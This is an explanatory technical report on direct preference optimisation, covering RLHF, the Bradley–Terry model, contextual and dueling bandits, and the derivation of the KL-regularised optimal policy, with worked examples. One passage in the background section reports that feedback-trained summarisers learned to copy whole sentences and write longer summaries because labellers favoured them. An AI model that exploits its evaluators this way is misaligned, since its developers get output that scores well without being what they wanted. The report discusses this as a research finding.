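# Direct preference optimisation as reward learning in a contextual bandit

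## Background: learning from compared responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a person, or sometimes another model, has labelled one response as preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO minimises a single classification loss over the pairs, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

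The shortcut rests on algebra that relates a reward to the behaviour that is optimal for it. In that algebra, a whole response counts as one decision that earns one reward, a setting known in decision theory as a contextual bandit. Both DPO and RLHF are used for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can use the result of the check as the reward in reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes.

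### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. Generation consists of drawing one token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again, until the draw produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

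$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy. If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36, their product. Longer responses have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

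Computing this number for one response takes little computation, since a single pass through the network yields every factor. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible responses of just two tokens. DPO is interesting largely because of how it avoids such a sum.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Training raises $\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$ for each token of the demonstrated response, usually leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss. The resulting model answers in the manner of its demonstrations. It normally serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model from which later training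 starts and against which drift is measured.

However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the supervised loss used for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. The loss also rewards the model for imitating both poor and good demonstrations. And a demonstration shows one acceptable response but not which others would have been worse.

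### Preference data

A preference dataset supplies that missing information. Each entry is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the preferred response and the other response (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Both responses are usually samples from the supervised model. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more strongly, and the other trails off, remarking that it is all basically physics. The annotator picks the first.

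The main reason for collecting comparisons is that recognising a better response is easier than writing one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is hard to demonstrate in a body with non-human joints, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for it, but people can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. About an hour of these judgements was enough to train the behaviour.

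Absolute scores would carry more information per label if people could give them reliably. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

Comparisons are still noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts and agreed among themselves on about 60% of choices, where random guessing would give 25%. The data is also expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around half a million dollars. He also warns that the preferred response is only better than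 the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With labels this noisy, a strict ranking of responses is a poor description of what annotators do. A better one gives the probability of each choice. The standard tool is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It gives $\sigma(0)=0.5$, $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$ and $\sigma(2)\approx 0.881$. Changing the sign of $z$ gives the complement, so $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.119$.

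The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number that nobody observes directly, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability of the choice:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first form by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

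The rest of this report uses an example small enough to compute by hand. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the worst response is the most likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats A with probability $\sigma(2)\approx 0.881$. C beats B with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$, and B beats A with the same probability because the difference in reward is also 1. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same three probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant, and DPO depends on this ambiguity.

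Whether people choose this way is an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues already changed the formula to allow for a constant rate of random answers.

### Two-stage RLHF

After supervised fine-tuning, the established method fits a reward model to such comparisons and then optimises the policy against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to do the labelling. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for reward modelling and 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning.

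**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with an extra linear layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

which is the negative log-probability, under Bradley–Terry, of the choices that the annotators made. Take a pair in which the annotator preferred C to A. A reward model that scores C two points higher has a loss of 0.127 on this pair. One that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693, and one that scores A two points higher has a loss of 2.127.

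The gap stops growing if the data contain some disagreement. If annotators compare A and C many times and choose C 88.1% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.881/0.119)\approx 2$, the true difference in reward. The data still don't determine the constant, so developers fix it by convention. For instance, Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset average zero.

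**The objective for the policy.** Simply maximising the learned reward would be a mistake, because the reward model has seen only responses of the kind in its training data and its scores can be badly off elsewhere. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from the policy:

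$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose training swaps the probabilities of A and C, giving 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence is then $0.2\log 0.4+0.3\log 1+0.5\log 2.5\approx 0.27$. A policy that always returns C has a divergence of $\log 5\approx 1.61$.

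Subtracting this charge from the expected reward gives the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy. If we use the example's true rewards instead of learned ones, the three policies compare as follows.

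| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Swapped (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.30 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

Of the three policies, the swapped one is best at $\beta=1$, where always returning C is worse than not training. At $\beta=0.1$, always returning C is best.

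The penalty preserves some variety in the responses, as well as keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their annotators judged only the style of a continuation.

**Optimising the policy.** Ordinary gradient descent cannot be applied to this objective directly, since generation involves discrete draws of tokens and no gradient passes through a draw. Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty by trial. At each step the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Each response then receives the reward

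$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

whose average over the policy's own responses is exactly the objective above. An update rule then makes high-reward responses more likely. The usual rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how far any one update moves the policy.

This step uses most of the computing resources. As Wang and colleagues note, the procedure keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which stabilises the updates by predicting the reward to come from a partly written response. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward and value models the same size. In their largest runs, each of the four networks had 6.7 billion parameters, for a total of about 27 billion. The policy must also write new responses throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues generated two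 million responses to train each policy, even for the style tasks, where 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the reward model.

Developers accept the cost of training on human feedback because people prefer the resulting models' output. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none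 of the training data had much the same preference.

A policy trained on comparisons learns whatever they reward, which can differ from what the developers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers liked the results, possibly because they could quickly judge accuracy by checking for copied text.

### Earlier work, and the question behind DPO

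Learning from comparisons predates its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and trained the agents on that reward with reinforcement learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models and added the KL penalty, following earlier work on dialogue and music.

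Methods that learn a policy from comparisons without first fitting a reward date back to at least 2012. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) separates methods that learn a reward function or a preference model from methods that learn a policy directly, and lists work by Wilson and colleagues from 2012 among the direct ones. According to Christiano and colleagues, that work assumed that people judge behaviour by its distance from an unknown target policy, and inferred the target from the comparisons without reinforcement learning. But the target was a linear function of hand-coded features, and the "human" feedback was synthetic, so it was unclear whether the idea would work on complex tasks or with real people.

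Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then spends most of its computation deriving a policy from that model. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether one could instead fit the policy directly to the same comparisons, keeping the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL-regularised objective.

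## The contextual bandit setting

The contextual bandit treats a whole response as one decision with one reward. This fits some uses of a language model much better than others.

### Definition

The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler with several machines to choose from wants to find the one that pays best, and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives some information before each choice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing a patient's history and symptoms. The doctor observes how the patient does on that treatment, but not how the same patient would have done on another.

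Each round has three steps:

1. A context $x$ arrives.
2. The learner draws an action $y$ from its policy $\pi(y\mid x)$.
3. The learner receives a reward whose distribution depends on $x$ and $y$ alone.

Writing $r(x,y)$ for the average reward of an action in a context, the learner looks for a policy with a high value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

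Subtracting the KL penalty from $J$ gives the KL-regularised objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) treats RLHF as a KL-regularised contextual bandit.

| Bandit | Medical example | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient's history and symptoms | The prompt $x$ |
| Action, or arm | A treatment | The whole response $y$ |
| Reward | The patient's outcome | $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly |
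| Policy | A rule for choosing treatments | The language model $\pi(y\mid x)$ |

No learner could try every possible response, and few prompts recur word for word. Learning therefore depends on how well the network generalises from the prompts and responses in its training data.

Describing a whole response as one action agrees with describing it as a series of token draws, as long as nothing from outside enters the text between the first token and the last. Each token then only extends the text, so drawing the tokens in turn gives every response the same probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$, as drawing it in one go. Two-stage RLHF uses both descriptions. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q*, it fits the reward model to whole responses and then runs PPO token by token, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats the response as a single arm throughout.

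### The assumptions

The definition of the bandit and the form of the preference data together commit DPO to five assumptions.

1. **The reward depends only on the prompt and the response.** It can be noisy, but the noise must have the same distribution whenever the same pair occurs. A joke that falls flat because the user heard it yesterday breaks the assumption, unless the prompt includes yesterday's conversation.

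2. **The response ends the episode.** Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that lasts for one step. In a longer process, an action changes the state in which the next decision takes place, so its worth includes all the later rewards to which it leads. With one step, the worth of an action is just its reward, an equality on which the original derivation of DPO relies.

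3. **The response does not influence later prompts.** In the definition that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses, the next context has the same distribution whatever the previous context and action were. A user who rephrases a question after a poor answer violates this. During DPO training the assumption holds automatically, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset. It can fail once people use the model.

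4. **Both compared responses answer the same prompt.** This is a condition on the data, since an ordinary bandit has no pairs. It spares annotators from having to weigh a good answer to a hard question against a passable answer to an easy one.

5. **Each label concerns whole responses.** If a ten-line proof goes wrong at line seven and loses the comparison, nothing in the label points to line seven.

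### Observed rewards, duels and fixed batches

Researchers use the vocabulary of bandits for several learning problems, which differ in what the learner observes and when.

In the standard contextual bandit, the learner sees a numerical reward only for the action it took, so it must balance trying uncertain actions against repeating those that have earned high rewards. The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost over all rounds relative to the best policy. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers has roughly this form. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) treats each question as a context and each sampled answer as one pull of an arm, with a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This case is easier than a typical bandit in one respect, because a single reward of 1 shows that the learner has found a best action.

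In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which of them wins. Yue, Broder and colleagues posed this problem with search engines in mind in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). A user's satisfaction with a page of results is hard to score numerically, but an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's links the user clicks. Each duel affects the results a real user receives, so regret measures how likely the best method would have been to beat the two methods the engine used.

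Yue and colleagues studied a version without contexts. They assumed that the methods have a fixed order from best to worst and that win probabilities are consistent with that order, as they are under the Bradley–Terry model. If the best of $K$ methods beats the runner-up with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the expected regret of their better algorithm after $T$ duels grows no faster than $(K/\varepsilon)\log T$.

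*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added contexts and dropped the assumption of a fixed order. It points out that a population can have circular preferences even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses D, E and F, and each comparison goes to one of the annotators at random. The first ranks them D, E, F, the second E, F, D, and the third F, D, E. Then D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D, each with probability 2/3. No response beats both of the others, so "the best response" has no obvious meaning.

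Dudík and colleagues propose to aim for a *von Neumann winner* instead. This is a random choice among the responses, with weights $w(y)$, that wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent $y'$:

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(y\succ y'\mid x)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\qquad\text{for every } y'$$

A response wins against itself with probability 1/2. In the circular example, the von Neumann winner gives each response weight 1/3. Against D, it wins with probability $\tfrac13\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac23\big)=\tfrac12$, and by symmetry the same holds against E and F.

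A von Neumann winner always exists. To prove this, Dudík and colleagues treat the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a response and one gains what the other loses. The game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a randomised strategy that at least breaks even against every opponent. With contexts, the argument is the same except that the players choose policies instead of responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and one response has the highest reward, that response beats each of the others more than half the time, so the von Neumann winner for that prompt always returns it, as it does C in the example with A, B and C.

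In its original setting, DPO trains on a fixed batch of already labelled comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues distinguish it on this basis from dueling bandits, which receive their labels during learning. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) calls methods like DPO offline because they draw no new responses from the policy during training.

The learner therefore cannot obtain new comparisons for responses that become more likely during training. It does no exploration, and the result depends on the data's coverage, which is how far the data include the responses a trained policy might produce. Only the quality of the final policy matters, not regret during learning, because any harm from bad responses in the batch has already occurred. Two-stage RLHF lies in between, since it also starts from a fixed set of labels but then generates new responses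 for the reward model to score.

### Comparisons and ratings in theory

A fixed batch could instead contain ratings, where an annotator gives each response a number. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, ask when comparisons are better than ratings. They assume finitely many contexts and actions, with an unknown reward for each context-action pair. They measure a policy by its shortfall, the amount by which its expected reward falls below the best policy's, without a KL penalty.

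Ji and colleagues model annotators as distorting the true reward but keeping the order right on average. For example, if the average rating is the square of the reward, rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, which makes the two responses harder to tell apart. They construct a case with this distortion in which the shortfall after $n$ ratings is at least proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, even though the data cover every action evenly. In another case, with weaker coverage and heavy-tailed noise, a standard cautious algorithm that marks down actions with few ratings retains a constant shortfall however many ratings it receives.

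For comparisons, the analysis assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true, undistorted rewards, and that the data cover the actions of an optimal policy well enough. The algorithm fits rewards by maximum likelihood, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function still compatible with the data. The policy's shortfall is at most proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. At these rates, reducing the bound on the shortfall tenfold takes 100 times as many comparisons, but 10,000 times as many ratings.

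This result concerns rates, and a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy. The bound for comparisons contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of entries in the table. With rewards between 0 and 1 and only 100 entries, the factor is already about 22,000. The algorithm also differs from DPO, which has no worst-case step of this kind.

More importantly, the model gives ratings a bias that comparisons do not have. When Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to both, comparisons lose their advantage. They consider one context and two actions, with average ratings between 0 and 1 and noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$ (here $\sigma$ is a noise level, not the logistic function). The number of ratings needed to find the better action is then less than $\sigma^2/4$ times the number of comparisons. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever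 $\sigma\le 2$, even if the noise has a standard deviation twice the range of the average ratings. Part of the reason is that the Bradley–Terry model makes comparisons noisy when rewards are close. With a gap of at most 1, the better action wins at most 73% of the time.

In this theory, comparisons are better than ratings only if people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. Ji and colleagues think this is likely, but they infer it from the practical success of preference-based methods rather than measuring it. In Ziegler and colleagues' synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores, which is at least consistent with the benefit of comparisons coming from human psychology.

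### A question, a chat and an agent

How well the assumptions hold depends on how the model is used. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, reads the answer and leaves. The answer ends the episode and has little effect on what anyone asks next. Annotators can also easily compare two complete answers to the same question. This is close to the single-turn dialogue on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO.

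The weak point of this setting is its assumption that the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. A physicist and a child may type the same question and want different answers. When a description of the reader is available, adding it to the prompt solves the problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a user's profile as the main example of a context.

Now suppose the user reports a headache in a chat. The model could list common causes or ask how long the headache has lasted, and the user's next message depends on which reply it gives. If the developer treats each turn as a separate episode, with the conversation so far as the prompt, this dependence violates the assumption that replies do not affect later prompts.

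Bandit methods can still be used on such data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* allows contexts to depend on earlier actions, and distinguishes bandits from reinforcement learning by their goal, since a bandit learner doesn't try to influence future contexts. In the chat, the question about the headache therefore gets no credit for the better advice it makes possible two turns later, unless the annotator considers later turns when judging it.

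Alternatively, the developer could treat the whole conversation as one response. That response would include the user's messages, so it would not be a single action drawn from the policy. Two conversations would also share only their opening prompt, because the user sends different messages after different first replies. The later replies would therefore answer different prompts.

An agent that calls tools breaks more of the assumptions. *OLIVIA* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a task, then repeatedly chooses an action and adds the resulting observation to its history until it stops or runs out of steps. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Its first search doesn't end the episode, because the agent has to act on the results. Fares and outages vary from day to day, so the same actions can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, and the reward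 depends on more than the prompt and the agent's output. A completed booking also changes the traveller's calendar and bank balance, which can affect the next task.

Comparing two runs step by step is fair only until their searches first differ, because after that the agents see different results and so face different prompts. Comparing complete runs avoids this problem and keeps the assumption that labels apply to whole responses, but such a label gives little information. A run that books the wrong date after twenty sensible steps gets the same label as one in which every step was a mistake.

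## Rewards and the policies that are optimal for them

In two-stage RLHF, PPO searches for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. In theory no search is necessary, because a short formula gives the optimal policy's probability for each response under a given reward function. The formula is of little direct use for training because it contains a sum over all possible responses. DPO uses it in reverse, starting from a policy and working out which rewards would make that policy optimal.

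### The optimal policy for one prompt

Fix a prompt $x$. The KL-regularised objective for this prompt is

$$J_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Since $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, both terms in the brackets fit under one logarithm:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

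The numerator on the right is a positive weight for each response, its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. These weights do not usually add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution $\pi_r$:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

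The numerator therefore equals $Z(x)\,\pi_r(y\mid x)$. Substituting this and averaging over responses drawn from $\pi$ gives

$$J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not involve $\pi$, so the choice of policy affects only the second. That KL divergence is positive unless $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$. This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from $\log u\le u-1$ because, over the responses with $\pi>0$, the sum $\sum\pi\log(\pi_r/\pi)$ is at most $\sum(\pi_r-\pi)\le 0$. The maximum of the objective is therefore $\beta\log Z(x)$, and only $\pi_r$ reaches it. A policy can use a different distribution for every prompt, so using $\pi_r$ for each one also maximises the average over prompts.

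In the running example with $\beta=1$, the weights of A, B and C are 0.5, $0.3e\approx 0.815$ and $0.2e^2\approx 1.478$. They add up to $Z=2.793$, so the optimal policy assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. C, the least likely response under the reference policy, is the most likely under the optimal policy.

The best attainable value is $\log 2.793\approx 1.03$, and each of the three policies compared in the background section falls short of it by exactly its divergence from $\pi_r$. The shortfall is 0.33 for the reference policy, 0.64 for the policy that always returns C, and about 0.002 for the policy that swaps the probabilities of A and C.

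*EXACT* (2026) derives the same policy using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalised reward that PPO assigns to each sampled response, is the same for every response. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the objective, so at the optimum they all equal $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the example, the penalised reward is $0+1.027$ for A, $1+0.027$ for B and $2-0.973$ for C.

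The weight $\beta$ sets how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy:

| β | Z | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Best value, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.076 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.793 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 13.64 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 × 10⁷ | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 1.84 |

The optimal policy depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect on this policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$ (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at $\beta=1$ therefore give the policy in the row for $\beta=0.5$. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can still have different optimal policies.

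### Earlier uses of the formula

The exponential form is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used a similar form to control robot arms. Their problem also has a single step, in which a controller observes a state, chooses motor commands and earns an immediate reward. The algorithm weights each sampled action by its probability under the current policy times an exponential transformation of its reward. It divides these weights by their sum, which is easy to compute because it covers only the sampled actions, and fits the next policy to the weighted sample. On a simulated arm with three degrees of freedom, about two hours of training produced commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. Peters and Schaal derived the weights from expectation–maximisation,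 which repeatedly improves a lower bound, rather than from a KL penalty.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, started from a constraint. They looked for the largest expected improvement over a sampling policy $\mu$, on condition that the KL divergence from $\mu$ stays below a fixed limit. The multiplier for this constraint plays the part of $\beta$, and the solution is

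$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\big(R(s,a)-V(s)\big)\Big)$$

where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $R(s,a)$ the total reward that follows it and $V(s)$ the average total reward from that state under $\mu$. The sampling policy replaces the reference policy, and the reward has a baseline subtracted from it.

For language models, Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved that it is optimal in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), using the same identity between the objective and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. They interpret the proof as showing that KL-regularised reinforcement learning fits a model to a target distribution, even though its designers describe it as maximising a reward.

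In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the target $\pi_r$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. They argue that the KL term is crucial. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

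They also list a result that their account does not explain. Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rises during RLHF training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The closed form offers a partial explanation. For small departures from the reference policy, it gives a gain in expected reward of about $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. In the example, $v=0.61$, and at $\beta=1$ the approximation gives a gain of 0.63, while the true gain is 0.65. The explanation is incomplete because a policy partway through training need not be optimal for any $\beta$.

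### Premises of the derivation

The four conditions the derivation needs do not include the Bradley–Terry model, because the closed form holds for any reward function, whether it comes from comparisons, ratings or a program that checks answers.

The maximisation has to range over every distribution over responses, and a given network may be unable to represent $\pi_r$, which matters once training begins. The identity still holds when we consider fewer policies. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy in a restricted class is the one with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$.

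The reference policy must give positive probability to every response under consideration. If it gives a response probability zero, that response has zero weight whatever its reward, and any policy that could return it would incur an infinite penalty. Language models normally meet this condition because their softmax output layer gives every token a positive probability. Many responses are still so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them.

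Rewards have to be finite. Korbak, Perez and Buckley consider a dialogue system that must never swear, which means a reward of minus infinity for any response that contains a curse. The formula still gives a sensible policy, which is the reference policy with the cursing responses removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up. But the logarithm of zero is not finite, so we can't recover a finite reward for the banned responses from the policy. If responses can be arbitrarily long, $Z(x)$ also has to be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee.

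Finally, $\beta$ must be positive. At $\beta=0$ the formula divides by zero, and the objective reduces to plain expected reward. If two responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is then optimal, so the reward no longer determines a unique policy.

### What the partition function measures

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it also determines the highest attainable value of the objective, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues describe this value as the soft value function of the reference policy. It lies between the average reward of the reference policy, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the highest reward of any response, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. In the example these limits are 0.70 and 2.

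$Z(x)$ is a sum over all responses, so it is infeasible to compute exactly for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, responses of length 100 alone. Each response would need a probability from the reference policy and a score from the reward model.

An alternative is to estimate $Z(x)$ by sampling, because it is the average of $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over responses drawn from the reference policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses sampling to estimate the best attainable value for questions where a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. If a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's answers are correct, then $Z(x)=1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. Only $p$ is unknown, and a few samples give a rough estimate of it. For $p=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, $Z(x)$ is about 1.43.

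With other rewards, sampling can estimate the partition function very poorly. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the difficult case as a reward distribution with a long right tail, in which rare responses have large rewards. Suppose one response in a million has reward 2, all the others have reward 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The rare response contributes $10^{-6}e^{20}\approx 485$ to the partition function and the others contribute about 1 in total, so $Z\approx 486$. A thousand samples will miss the rare response 99.9% of the time and yield an estimate of 1. This error also matters for the policy, because the optimal policy returns the rare response with probability 0.998.

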